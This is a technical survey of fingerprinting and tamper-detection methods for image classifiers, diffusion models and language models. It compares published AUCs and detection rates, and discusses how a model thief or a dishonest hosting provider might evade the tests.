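| Extraction from probabilities | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Extraction from labels | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Extraction from labels with adversarial training | 0.06 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

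Overall, AKH did about as well as the best published methods, and it did better than all of them on the flower classifiers. Even random photographs were enough to detect every fine-tuned copy, so a good result on fine-tuned copies isn't evidence that a sophisticated method is worth the extra effort.

Part of this comes from the collections. In SACBench, the models vary little, and derivatives and independent models differ clearly in how often they repeat the protected model's mistakes. SAC relies on this difference, so SACBench suits the method it was introduced with. In ModelReuse, the two groups overlap much more. The difference between the collections probably also explains why adversarial training seems to make extracted copies easier to catch in the last row of the table. Only SACBench contains adversarially trained extracted copies, while the row above averages over both collections.

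FingerBench could have a similar bias. Yang and Lai built it for their own method, and its two groups of models differ in their training pictures as well as their ancestry. Running AKH on FingerBench would take little compute and show how close an owner could get to NaturalFinger's 0.911 with a few misclassified photographs. Yang and Lai's paper predates AKH, and none of the later comparisons uses FingerBench.

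### The case for generated inputs

None of the four methods that Godinot and colleagues tested uses a generative model, so their results don't show that generated inputs are unnecessary. Yang and colleagues make a more direct comparison in the AnaFP paper, where they ran AKH alongside MarginFinger and GMFIP, a 2025 method that trains a generator to produce fingerprint samples. For each task, they tested all methods on 120 derivatives and 120 independent models that were not used to make the fingerprints. The figures are AUCs.

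| Method | Inputs | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnaFP | Slightly changed photographs or digits | 0.957 | 0.893 | 0.963 |
| GMFIP | Output of a generator | 0.814 | 0.781 | 0.892 |
| AKH | Unchanged, misclassified pictures | 0.723 | 0.802 | 0.851 |
| MarginFinger | Output of a GAN | 0.671 | 0.630 | 0.653 |

GMFIP outperformed AKH on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. On CIFAR-100 it was slightly worse, but the gap was much smaller than GMFIP's standard deviation of 0.075. MarginFinger was worse than AKH on all three datasets. A generator can therefore help, but it doesn't guarantee an advantage over existing photographs, and the best method in the table doesn't use a generator.

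GMFIP's advantage on CIFAR-10 comes from copies that the thief has altered substantially. For copies fine-tuned after weight noise was added, its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.716 for AKH. For adversarially trained copies, GMFIP scored 0.711 and AKH 0.627. AKH did better on copies that were simply fine-tuned, scoring 0.848 to GMFIP's 0.779. Neither method separated distilled copies well from unrelated models, with AUCs of 0.591 and 0.616.

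Geng and colleagues found AKH even weaker against adversarial training, with AUCs of 0.531 on CIFAR-10 and 0.221 on CIFAR-100 for a ResNet-18 classifier. This seems to contradict the 92 per cent detection rate on SACBench. The results probably differ because Guan and colleagues trained their hardened copies on the protected model's labels, including its mistakes. If the thief uses true labels, as is usual in adversarial training, the training does not teach the copy those mistakes. A thief with correctly labelled pictures could therefore evade a test that relies on misclassified photographs.

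Liu and Zhong's comparison also supports generated inputs, since both of the GAN methods they invented beat both versions of SAC on two of the three datasets. But Yang and colleagues' mixed result is more informative, because they had no stake in GMFIP or MarginFinger.

### The 2026 comparisons

Guang Yang, Ziye Geng, Yihang Chen and Changqing Luo wrote the AnaFP, IrisFP and LiteGuard papers, all from March 2026. Each reports AUCs on CIFAR-100 and includes several of the same older methods. UAP uses one pixel pattern that changes a model's answers on many pictures.

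| Method | AnaFP paper | IrisFP paper (ResNet-18) | LiteGuard paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's new method | 0.893 | 0.916 | 0.936 |
| ADV-TRA | 0.850 | 0.806 | 0.845 |
| UAP | 0.806 | 0.761 | 0.752 |
| AKH | 0.802 | 0.785 | not included |
| IPGuard | 0.725 | 0.654 | 0.708 |

Each new method scores highest in its own paper, but none of the papers compares it with the other two. The older methods' scores vary by up to 0.07 between papers, even though the researchers and dataset are the same. The new methods' scores differ by at most 0.043, so the first row doesn't show which is best. The conditions differ as well. IrisFP used 200 queries. LiteGuard's verifiers work on a model's full output, while AnaFP and IrisFP need only labels. Yang and colleagues also tested LiteGuard with the smallest possible reference pool, the setting it was designed for.

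Adversarially trained copies are still difficult for the newest methods to identify. IrisFP's AUC for these copies of a ResNet-18 was 0.929 on CIFAR-10 but 0.545 on Tiny-ImageNet, barely above chance. On handwritten digits it was 0.704, well below UAP's 0.946.

Of the three papers, only the AnaFP paper tests fingerprints made by a generator, such as a GAN. All three cite NaturalFinger, but none tests it or GanFinger. Liu and Zhong don't include either method in their table. The evidence for NaturalFinger's latent search therefore still comes from the people who proposed it.

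### What remains untested

Yang and Lai tested NaturalFinger only on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels. Liu and Zhong's largest images are 64 by 64. Larger photographs require a better generator, and a pool of larger classifiers takes more computation to train, so these small-scale results are weak evidence of how a latent search would perform on a commercial classifier.

The largest architecture in the 2026 papers is ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that Geng and colleagues used for Tiny-ImageNet. It is small by current standards, and the papers include no large general-purpose model that classifies images as one of many tasks. On ViT-B/16, IrisFP's AUC was 0.887, compared with 0.806 for AKH.

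The ViT experiment also omits the independent models that are hardest to tell from copies, those fine-tuned from the same public network as the protected model. Geng and colleagues made the protected model by fine-tuning a publicly available network, as many companies do, but their independent models had six other architectures and were all trained from scratch. A competitor that fine-tuned the same public network would be innocent of copying, but its model would share most of its training history with the protected one and might well match it on many samples. An owner who fine-tuned a public network should include several such models in the reference pool and reserve others for testing.

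The thieves in these collections also use general-purpose modifications rather than ones designed to evade detection. Godinot and colleagues list such evasion as an open problem. A thief who knows how NaturalFinger works could build a reference pool around the stolen model, generate a few thousand samples, and train the copy to answer them as independent models do. This might also change the copy's answers to the owner's secret samples, depending on how much the thief's search and the owner's find the same weaknesses. Yang and Lai didn't measure that overlap.

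## Generated inputs that reveal whether a deployed model was altered

A tamper test checks whether a hosting company still runs exactly the agreed model. It needs inputs whose predicted labels change when anyone alters the weights, even slightly. Researchers first made these inputs by adjusting the pixels of photographs, and later by searching the latent space of a generative model.

### Sensitive samples

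He and colleagues took the first route in VerIDeep. Let $W$ be the model's weights and $f(W,x)$ its class probabilities for a picture $x$. A small change $\Delta w$ to the weights shifts each probability by roughly its gradient with respect to the weights, times $\Delta w$. The owner doesn't know $\Delta w$ in advance, so the method looks for a picture $v$ at which these gradients are large overall:

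$$v = \arg\max_x \left\lVert \frac{\partial f(W,x)}{\partial W} \right\rVert_F^2$$

The expression sums the squared gradients of each probability with respect to each weight. The search starts from a photograph and uses gradient ascent to increase this sum for at most 1,000 steps, stopping early if the picture drifts too far from the original.

He and colleagues include only the weights of the last layer, because every attack they knew of altered that layer. The expression then has a simple form. With two classes of probability $p$ and $1-p$, and $h$ for the values that enter the last layer, it equals

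$$4p^2(1-p)^2\,\lVert h\rVert^2.$$

The part that depends on $p$ is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.0004 at $p = 0.99$, so the search pushes pictures towards the decision boundary even though the objective has no boundary term. The other part rewards large inputs to the last layer. In a one-layer face classifier, those inputs are the pixels, which would explain why its samples were brighter than the photographs.

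A single sample can miss some changes to a model. If a neuron outputs zero for a picture, small changes to the weights that carry its output onwards don't affect the answer. He et al. therefore generate 100 candidates and pick a few that together activate as many neurons as possible. Ten samples for a face recogniser activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons.

The table gives the share of trials in which at least one label changed, in per cent.

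| Alteration | One sample | Two samples | Five samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan in a face recogniser | 94.1 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Traffic-sign classifier that misreads stop signs | 87.7 | 99.97 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier compressed from 32 to 8 bits per weight | 50.3 | 84.7 | 99.1 |

Testing with two ordinary pictures detected the altered traffic-sign classifier in only 10.6 per cent of trials. The conference version, *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), reports that generated inputs require up to a thousand times fewer queries.

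These rates are averages over 10,000 trials, which seem to have used new samples each time but the same altered model. If so, the 99.8 per cent means that nearly every pair of samples exposes that particular trojan, not that the method would catch nearly every trojan. He and colleagues also argue that false alarms can't occur, because an unaltered network always gives the same answer to the same picture. That is less certain for samples close to a boundary, where a different processor may round the numbers differently and change the label. A legitimate update to the model also sets off the test, so the owner needs new samples after each one.

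### PublicCheck's search in latent space

Making sensitive samples requires access to the model's gradients. Wang and colleagues designed PublicCheck for people who make samples but can only query the model, for instance because they resell it as an encrypted file. A trusted server makes the samples and gives them to anyone who has paid for the service. The method has five steps.

1. An encoder turns a real training picture into a latent vector $z$.
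2. A search finds the smallest shift $\Delta z$ at which the decoded picture gets a new label.
3. The server draws random shifts around that value and decodes each one into a picture.
4. A filter discards pictures that look unlike real ones.
5. The server stores each remaining picture with the original model's label. A customer later sends a few of them to the provider, and a single different label means that the model has changed.

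In the second step, with $G$ for the decoder, $y$ for the original label and $f_c$ for the probability of class $c$, the search lowers the loss

$$L(\Delta z) = \max\Bigl(0,\; \log f_y\bigl(G(z+\Delta z)\bigr) - \max_{c \neq y} \log f_c\bigl(G(z+\Delta z)\bigr)\Bigr),$$

which reaches zero when another class catches up with $y$. Since the model's gradients are unavailable, the search uses an evolution strategy. It draws shifts from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, computes the loss for each, and estimates how the average loss changes with $\mu$:

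$$\nabla_\mu J = \mathbb{E}\left[L(\Delta z)\,\frac{\Delta z - \mu}{\sigma^2}\right]$$

Suppose one latent number controls the slant of a handwritten 7, and the classifier reads the digit as a 1 once the shift in that number exceeds 0.30. Two shifts drawn from a distribution with mean 0.20 and standard deviation $\sigma = 0.05$ are 0.15 and 0.25, with losses of 0.8 and 0.4. Multiplying each loss by the draw minus the mean, then dividing by $\sigma^2$, gives −16 and 8, which average −4. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.005 then raises the mean by 0.02 to 0.22, closer to the boundary.

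Computing the loss still requires class probabilities. If a model returns only labels, the server would have to use the greedy search that Wang and colleagues mention as an alternative, which tries larger and larger shifts until the label changes.

When the mean reaches 0.30, about half the new draws fall short of the boundary and keep the label 7, and the rest cross it. Samples on both sides are useful because the boundary may move either way. For faces, Wang and colleagues use one set of latent codes for shape and style and another for colour and texture. They shift only the second set, so the face keeps its shape.

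The filter uses LPIPS, which measures the distance between two pictures' representations inside a trained image network. A sample passes if its distance to each of about ten real pictures of its predicted class is smaller than the average distance between those pictures. Roughly a quarter of the samples passed.

In *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, Bai, He and colleagues (2024) see little use in making samples without access to the model, since the owner has access and could make them. They also warn that if somebody has already altered the model that the server queries, a check using the samples will accept the altered version as genuine.

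### How many samples PublicCheck needs

Wang and colleagues tested classifiers of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, and faces. They planted three kinds of backdoor (also called trojans) and also pruned 15 to 24 per cent of the weights. The noise scale $\sigma$ had the largest effect on the detection rate, given here in per cent.

| Noise scale | One sample | Two samples | Five samples | Samples needed for 100% | Time per CIFAR-10 sample |
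|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 65.1 | 95.7 | 100 | 5 | 7.8 s |
| 0.05 | 59.0 | 94.9 | 100 | 5 | 2.1 s |
| 0.10 | 44.5 | 87.9 | 95.5 | 7 | 1.3 s |
| 0.50 | 30.3 | 53.4 | 84.3 | 9 | 0.6 s |

Using less noise keeps PublicCheck's samples closer to the decision boundary but makes them slower to generate. At the default noise scale of 0.05, PublicCheck took 9 seconds to generate a face sample, while a sensitive sample took 369 seconds, including the time to select the best ten from 100. On a pruned CIFAR-10 classifier, two PublicCheck samples detected the change 98 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for two sensitive samples and less than 10 per cent for two random training images.

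The jump in detection from one sample to two is too large for random draws. If one sample misses 41 per cent of the time, two independent samples will both miss at least 17 per cent of the time on average (0.41²). That limits detection to 83 per cent, but the table lists 94.9 per cent. Pairs with one sample on each side of the boundary could do this well, because a boundary that moves in one direction flips samples on only one side. But Wang and colleagues describe the selection as random, so the figures for small numbers of samples need an explanation that the paper doesn't give.

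PublicCheck detected tampering more often from a single sample when the server could train a substitute for the original model, tamper with it, and search for pictures on which the two versions give different outputs. The detection rate rose by 22 percentage points for digits and about 11 for CIFAR-10. Both variants needed five samples to reach 100 per cent.

### More sensitive samples

Three later methods return to adjusting pixels. IBSF, by Bai, He and colleagues, moves a picture to a point where several classes have nearly equal probabilities, so a small shift of the boundary in almost any direction changes the label. In *SDBF*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2025) look for steep boundaries by making the highest logits equal and large. He, Bai and colleagues (2024) introduced MiSentry in *Towards Stricter Black-box Integrity Verification of Deep Neural Network Models*. It maximises the disagreement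 between the original model and a set of altered versions, while keeping the model about as uncertain as it is on ordinary pictures.

Hoque and colleagues compared all five methods on nine combinations of architecture and dataset, up to a vision transformer on ImageNet. They altered each classifier in 30 ways. The table shows how often a sample changed label, in per cent.

| Alteration | Sensitive samples | PublicCheck | IBSF | SDBF | MiSentry | Ordinary pictures |
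|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of the last layer | 0.01 | 2.5 | 15.5 | 21.4 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Redirecting one chosen picture | 18.9 | 5.6 | 13.2 | 19.0 | 4.5 | 0.86 |
| Backdoor | 30.6 | 49.8 | 76.3 | 79.4 | 38.7 | 6.4 |
| Flipping up to five bits | 0.03 | 25.7 | 47.2 | 48.0 | 10.0 | 2.3 |
| Storing weights in 4 to 8 bits | 18.8 | 51.7 | 61.0 | 66.4 | 43.0 | 21.1 |
| Pruning | 9.7 | 40.8 | 61.4 | 62.0 | 28.1 | 11.6 |
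| Average | 13.0 | 29.4 | 45.8 | 49.4 | 20.8 | 7.1 |

PublicCheck looks much weaker here than in its own paper. With an average detection rate of 29.4 per cent per sample, five independent samples would expose at most 82 per cent of these altered models. For last-layer fine-tuning, the limit is 12 per cent. That fine-tuning changed the model very little, because Hoque and colleagues stopped training as soon as one test prediction changed. Wang and colleagues' backdoors and pruning altered the model far more. Five queries may therefore be enough to detect heavy pruning but not a minimal edit.

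Sensitive samples did worse than ordinary pictures on four of the six alterations, including fine-tuning of the layer they target. This may be because the version that Hoque and colleagues adapted from released code uses logarithms of the probabilities. With logarithms, the two-class calculation above no longer favours inputs at the boundary.

### Why sensitivity makes queries recognisable

All these tests assume that the provider treats the samples like any other query. A provider that recognises them can answer them from a stored copy of the original model and use the altered one for all other queries. The samples' sensitivity to changes in the model helps the provider do this, and Hoque and colleagues' theorem sets a lower limit on how much it helps.

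For a collection $T$ of alterations, let $s_T(x)$ be the probability that an alteration drawn from $T$ changes the label of $x$. The sensitivity gap $\Delta_T$ is the average of $s_T$ over fingerprint samples minus its average over ordinary pictures. With $P_F$ and $P_G$ for the distributions of the two kinds of input, the theorem states that

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_F, P_G) \ge |\Delta_T| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{BA}_{\mathrm{opt}} \ge \frac{1+|\Delta_T|}{2}.$$

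TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. $\mathrm{BA}_{\mathrm{opt}}$ is the highest balanced accuracy any detector can achieve. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on fingerprint samples and its accuracy on ordinary pictures, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

For any way of scoring inputs between 0 and 1, the average scores of the two groups differ by at most the total variation distance. Sensitivity is such a score because it is a probability, so the distance must be at least as large as the sensitivity gap. The second inequality follows because the best possible detector has a balanced accuracy of $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$.

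PublicCheck samples change label 29.4 per cent of the time, compared with 7.1 per cent for ordinary pictures. The gap is 0.223, so some detector must reach a balanced accuracy of at least 61.1 per cent. The theorem holds for every choice of $T$, so the kind of alteration with the widest gap gives the highest lower bound. For PublicCheck, the backdoor has the widest gap, 0.433, which gives a lower bound of 71.7 per cent.

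The theorem also limits how sensitive a well-hidden query can be. If no detector can exceed 55 per cent accuracy, the gap is at most 0.10, so the samples can change label at most 17 per cent of the time, about 2.4 times as often as ordinary pictures. The theorem therefore allows queries that are hard to recognise and still somewhat more efficient than ordinary ones, but none of the five methods comes close to this.

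Sensitivity explains only part of the problem. Sensitive samples have the smallest gap, 0.059, which guarantees a balanced accuracy of only 52.9 per cent. But a detector built for these samples caught 99.8 per cent of them.

Wang and colleagues had reported that PublicCheck's samples were hard to detect. In their tests, a classifier trained on up to 2,000 leaked samples per class scored exactly 50 per cent in every setting, no better than guessing, and a detector that found 91 per cent of pixel-based samples found only 2.3 per cent of PublicCheck's. Hoque and colleagues' detector later caught nearly all PublicCheck samples. The later result is more convincing, because one working detector is enough to show that detection is possible. The earlier detectors may simply have been poor, and the classifier's constant score suggests that it learned nothing.

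### What filtering does to the number of queries

If a detector catches a share $d$ of the samples, and a sample changes label with probability $S$, the chance that a query both gets past the filter and reveals the alteration is

$$p = (1-d)\,S,$$

provided that the two events are independent. For PublicCheck this gives 0.55 per cent. The measured figure was 0.38 per cent, because the filter removes the most sensitive samples more often than the others. Hoque and colleagues then calculated how many queries the owner needs to see ten changed labels with 95 per cent probability.

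| Queries | Labels changed before filtering | Labels changed after filtering | Queries needed after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 7.1% | 7.0% | 221 |
| MiSentry | 20.8% | 0.61% | 2,589 |
| PublicCheck | 29.4% | 0.38% | 4,082 |
| IBSF | 45.8% | 0.016% | 96,400 |
| Sensitive samples | 13.0% | 0.010% | 151,400 |
| SDBF | 49.4% | at most 0.0022% | at least 708,000 |

Without a filter, PublicCheck would need only about 50 queries. A provider could hardly evade a check that used ordinary pictures by answering them from the original model, because it would then be serving its customers the original model.

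Requiring ten changed labels is stricter than PublicCheck's own standard, which requires one. By the same calculation, seeing one change takes 42 ordinary pictures or 778 PublicCheck samples, so fewer ordinary pictures are still needed. The figure of 221 rests on an average over all the alterations, so it shouldn't be used to decide how many pictures a real check needs. Against last-layer fine-tuning, an owner would need about 1,250 ordinary pictures to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one changed label.

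These results apply when the provider knows which method the owner uses. The owner did best when the provider had prepared for MiSentry but the owner used PublicCheck. The filter then caught only 25 per cent of the samples, and the owner needed 66 queries, less than a third of the number required with ordinary pictures.

Hoque and colleagues say such cases are a small subset of the settings they tested, but PublicCheck's advantage may extend somewhat beyond them. A filter prepared only for the other four methods missed nearly half of PublicCheck's samples. By the formula above, 13 per cent of the queries would therefore still reveal the alteration, almost twice the rate for ordinary pictures. PublicCheck would probably keep some advantage even if the filter again removed the most sensitive samples first.

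An owner can't assume that the provider doesn't know the test samples. This is especially true with PublicCheck, because its trusted server sells samples to any customer and the provider could pose as one.

### MAZE and the price of hiding the queries

Hoque and colleagues also tried to make queries that even an informed provider would miss. They began with MiSentry, which already keeps the model's uncertainty within a range typical of ordinary pictures. On an ImageNet classifier, narrowing that range from all values to the middle fifth lowered detection from 95.0 to 72.4 per cent and the share of samples that changed label from 26.8 to 17.6 per cent.

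This helps the owner on balance, although the paper presents it as a loss of sensitivity. If filtering and label changes are independent, the share of queries that pass the filter and reveal the alteration rises from 1.3 to 4.9 per cent. That is still below the average of 7.0 per cent for ordinary pictures.

MAZE adds two restrictions. The model's internal representation of a sample must stay close to those of ordinary pictures, and the predicted class must score clearly enough above the others, which excludes many pictures near a boundary between classes. With these restrictions, a detector built for MAZE caught 60.5 per cent of the queries, compared with 96 to 100 per cent for the five earlier methods.

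Part of this improvement comes from MAZE's failure to find an acceptable change for 26 per cent of the queries, for which it used the original photograph. Without those queries, detection rises to 76.4 per cent. The samples that MAZE did change were hardly more sensitive than ordinary pictures, with 7.19 per cent changing label compared with 7.10 per cent of ordinary pictures.

Hoque and colleagues calculate that for ten changes, MAZE needs 216 queries without a filter in place, while ordinary pictures need 221 with one. The filter removes three quarters of MAZE's modified samples, so with it in place MAZE would need roughly four times as many queries as ordinary pictures. MAZE therefore gives an owner no reason to prefer generated queries when the provider knows the method.

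### Proof from hardware

A willing provider can also prove which model it runs. Some processors have a secure enclave, a protected area that reports which software it started with and signs the report with a key the provider can't forge. Tinfoil (2026), which sells access to models run this way, explains that the basic report isn't enough because it covers the software present at start-up, while the model's weights are loaded from disk later.

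Tinfoil's remedy is to include a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights in the start-up settings. The software splits the weights into 4-kilobyte blocks, computes a hash (a short code that changes if the data change) for each block, and combines the hashes step by step into a single 32-byte root hash. The signed report covers the root hash, and the customer can verify the report with every request. Each time the enclave reads a block, the operating system checks it against the root hash and does not deliver altered data.

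According to the company's own measurements, the extra data increase storage by 0.8 per cent and the time to load a model from a fast disk by about 80 per cent, but do not slow down responses to queries.

This check detects even a one-bit change, so it catches light fine-tuning that almost never changes the label of an ordinary picture. It uses no test queries that a provider could recognise, and a dishonest host can't fake it the way it could fake an ordinary checksum. However, the customer has to trust the maker of the processor, and the provider has to install the system. If the provider refuses, the customer can only send queries and compare the answers. Bai's group has extended this query-based approach to language models, most recently in *RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025).

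## Fingerprints for models that produce images or text

An unaltered classifier normally gives the same label each time it receives the same picture. An image generator starts from random noise, so the same prompt produces a different picture on every run. A language model draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a list of likely ones. The owner of either kind of generator therefore can't check a single output against an expected answer, as they could with a label. They must instead control the randomness, find inputs on which it has little effect, or collect many outputs and compare their distributions.

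### A QR code hidden in the noise

In the 2025 conference paper *Fingerprinting Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Teng, Quan and colleagues control the randomness and look for noise that only the protected model turns into a chosen QR code. A denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM) starts with pure noise $x_T$ and cleans it over $T$ steps. At each step it estimates the noise in the current picture, removes part of it and adds a little fresh noise $z_t$. The starting noise and the fresh noise together determine the final picture.

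The owner works backwards from the QR code $x_0$ and makes a series of ever noisier versions of it,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\tilde\varepsilon_t,$$

where $\tilde\varepsilon_t$ is noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls towards 0 as $t$ rises. The fresh noise that leads the protected model from each version to the next cleaner one is then

$$z_t = \frac{x_{t-1} - \hat\mu_t(x_t)}{\sigma_t}.$$

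Here $\hat\mu_t(x_t)$ is the model's own estimate of the cleaner picture, and $\sigma_t$ is the usual size of the fresh noise.

With ordinary random noise this makes a poor fingerprint, because many other models produce the same QR code. Models trained on different pictures can remove ordinary noise in almost the same way. Teng and colleagues therefore adjust the noise so that the series runs from pictures the model cleans well to pictures it cleans badly, which they call a "crossing route". At each $t$, ten optimisation steps lower

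$$\frac{T-t}{T}\,\lVert \varepsilon_\theta(x_t) - \tilde\varepsilon_t\rVert_2^2 \;-\; \frac{t-1}{T}\,\lVert\nabla x_t\rVert_1,$$

where $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the model's noise estimate. The squared error is small when that estimate is right. The other term rewards large differences between neighbouring pixels, which make the noise harder to estimate. At $t=1$ only the squared error counts, and at $t=T$ only the roughness. The region where a model starts to fail should differ between models, much as decision boundaries do.

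In tests on seven models, the code could be scanned only when the noise matched the model. It could still be scanned with all 22 pruned, fine-tuned or lower-precision versions, while two methods that use ordinary noise succeeded on 18 and 17 of them.

A dishonest owner can also exploit the weakness of ordinary noise. If they skip the adjustment, the noise may make an innocent model produce their QR code. An arbiter should therefore try the noise on unrelated models first.

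Teng and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier must supply the noise at every step, and a service that accepts only text doesn't allow this. The method suits a copy whose files the owner has obtained.

### Prompts that give the same picture every time

For some prompts, a text-to-image model produces almost the same picture regardless of the seed, the number that sets the starting noise. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation*, use these prompts as fingerprints. Many of them come from captions of training pictures the model has memorised, such as a shop's listing for pleated curtains.

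The measure is the average similarity between $K$ pictures made from one prompt with different seeds:

$$\bar s = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j} s(x_i, x_j).$$

A network trained to detect copied images supplies the similarity $s$. With the usual $K$ of 4, there are six pairs.

Generating four pictures for every caption in a training set would take too long, so the owner first records the model's error on each training picture and keeps only the prompts with low error. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, collapsing prompts fell below an error of 0.02 about 12.5 times as often as ordinary ones. If one prompt in 10,000 collapsed, filtering at that threshold would raise the share to about one in 800, and the owner would still have to generate about 3,200 pictures per usable prompt. The four prompts with the highest similarity become the fingerprint. In their Stable Diffusion experiments, Huang and colleagues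 skipped the filter and started from public lists of 500 prompts per model that were known to reproduce training pictures.

An owner who has the suspect model's files can optimise an input instead. A text encoder turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that guides the generator. The owner adjusts this embedding until pictures that start from different noise converge. The content of these pictures settles early, so the search runs only the first five or ten denoising steps and takes about 25 seconds per embedding. This resembles NaturalFinger's latent search, except that here the generator is the protected model.

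For the verdict, the owner measures $\bar s$ for 50 ordinary prompts on the protected model and calculates their mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$. With $\bar s_f$ for the suspect's average on the fingerprint prompts and $N = 50$, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar s_f - \mu_0}{\sigma_0\sqrt{1 + 1/N}}.$$

The t-statistic is converted into a p-value using Student's t-distribution with 49 degrees of freedom, and the suspect model counts as a derivative if the p-value is below $10^{-4}$. The fingerprint prompts must therefore score just over four standard deviations above the mean for ordinary prompts. If ordinary prompts averaged 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.08, the fingerprint prompts would need to score about 0.52.

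Four prompts with four pictures each make 16 queries. The table gives the p-values for fingerprints of Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Suspect model | Text prompts | Optimised embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | $1.6\times10^{-20}$ | $2.0\times10^{-18}$ |
| Deliberate v4 | $6.5\times10^{-8}$ | $6.1\times10^{-14}$ |
| Realistic Vision v2.0 | $5.0\times10^{-21}$ | $1.2\times10^{-18}$ |
| Version 1.4 with 30% of its weights pruned | $3.0\times10^{-16}$ | $7.2\times10^{-9}$ |

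All of them pass easily. The prompts also still worked when a service rewrote each query with a language model ($p = 1.3\times10^{-15}$). The most effective countermeasure, which adjusts the prompt's embedding, raised the p-value only to $2.3\times10^{-6}$ and increased the time per picture by about 40 per cent.

These p-values measure how unusual the suspect's score would be for an ordinary prompt on the protected model, not how often unrelated models reach that score, so they are not probabilities of a false accusation. The text-prompt experiments compare only Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, which gives two mismatched pairs. The reference prompts are also imaginative scenes written by GPT-4, while many fingerprint prompts are captions for products such as curtains, for which any competent model might produce fairly similar images.

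A separate experiment gives better evidence that collapse is specific to one model. Huang and colleagues trained four small generators on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture and data but different random seeds. Each model's fingerprint gave much lower p-values on that model than on the other three.

The test can also wrongly flag an honest service that stores its pictures or always uses the same seed. Such a service returns an identical picture when a prompt is repeated, so every prompt seems to collapse. The reference scores come from the protected model, so they don't account for this. Sending the suspect a few ordinary prompts as well would reveal the problem.

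Newer models may have fewer prompts that collapse, because their makers remove duplicate training pictures. Optimised embeddings still worked on Stable Diffusion 3, whose makers removed duplicates, but users can't type an embedding into a text box. Huang and colleagues tried three ways of turning embeddings into words, but none met the threshold. Embeddings also failed on one small model, DeciDiffusion, after 30 per cent pruning had left it unable to produce meaningful pictures.

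### Rare combinations of common words

*CSF* (Lee, Koo and Kwak, 2026) needs only a text interface and doesn't rely on memorised pictures. Its prompts combine common words in rare ways and leave some details unspecified, as in "a dangerous urban nocturnal animal". One model may mostly draw wolves and another foxes. Fine-tuning data will seldom contain such combinations, so a fine-tuned model should keep the tendencies of the original.

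They use 42 prompts and generate 30 pictures for each, at a cost of about $50 per model. CLIP, a network that matches pictures with words, gives each picture a list of probabilities over categories such as animal species. For one prompt, the suspect then has 30 such lists $p_i$ and a known base model has 30 lists $q_i$. The distance between them is

$$W = \min_{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=1}^{30}\lVert p_i - q_{\pi(i)}\rVert^2},$$

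where $\pi$ runs over all ways of pairing the two sets. Each prompt casts one vote for the nearest of six base models.

If a base model receives $s$ of the 42 votes, the estimated chance that another prompt would also produce a vote for it is $(s+1)/(42+2)$. Lee and colleagues attribute the suspect to that base model if the entire 95 per cent interval around the estimate lies above one half. All 13 derivatives met this standard, seven of them with all 42 votes. DreamShaper, a blend of fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, had the fewest votes, with 28.

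All 13 belong to one of the six candidate families. Votes from a model outside those families would also have to go to one of the six, and Lee and colleagues don't report how often one family would wrongly receive a clear majority. The 42 votes are also no more independent than a classifier's answers, so the interval is probably too narrow. Unlike with collapsing prompts, the owner can write new combinations at any time, so a thief can't remove them all through training.

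Neither method shows which of two related models came first. Huang and colleagues treat Stable Diffusion 1.5 as a derivative of version 1.4, while Lee and colleagues place version 1.4 in the family of 1.5. The owner needs dated records to prove that their model came first.

### Tamper tests for language models

*ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adapts sensitive samples to language models. With classifiers, a sample's sensitivity depends on the model's probabilities and on the size of $h$, the values entering its last layer. ESF drops the probabilities and searches for prompts that make $\lVert h\rVert$ large. This takes 147 seconds per prompt on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, compared with 509 seconds using the gradients of all layers.

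Bai and colleagues make 2,500 prompts and keep the 500 most sensitive. For each, they record the 50 tokens most likely to begin the original model's answer, and any other first token counts as evidence of tampering. To choose several prompts for a test, they start with a random one and repeatedly add the one farthest from those already chosen, as measured by $h$. With two prompts, this raised detection of one backdoor from 61.6 to 88.2 per cent.

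RESF, by Hu and colleagues, looks for prompts with a nearly certain answer whose certainty changes quickly when the weights change. With $H$ for the entropy of the first token, a measure of its uncertainty, and $\theta$ for the weights, the search maximises

$$\lVert\nabla_\theta H(x)\rVert_2 - \lambda H(x).$$

The verifier then sends each prompt up to 100 times and applies two checks. One raises an alarm if a token outside the recorded list appears too early. If such tokens have a total probability of 0.001 and the permitted false-alarm rate is 1 per cent, "too early" means within the first 11 queries.

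The other check starts at the 30th query and compares the token counts with the recorded probabilities $p_i$. It allows for a different temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, by fitting an exponent $\beta$ in

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^\beta}{\sum_j p_j^\beta}.$$

If the original model answers "yes" with probability 0.8 and "no" with probability 0.2, lowering the temperature to $\beta = 2$ changes these probabilities to 0.94 and 0.06. No temperature makes "no" the more common answer, so a clear majority of "no" answers suggests that the weights were altered.

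The table shows detection rates (in per cent) on the smallest Qwen model in both studies. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

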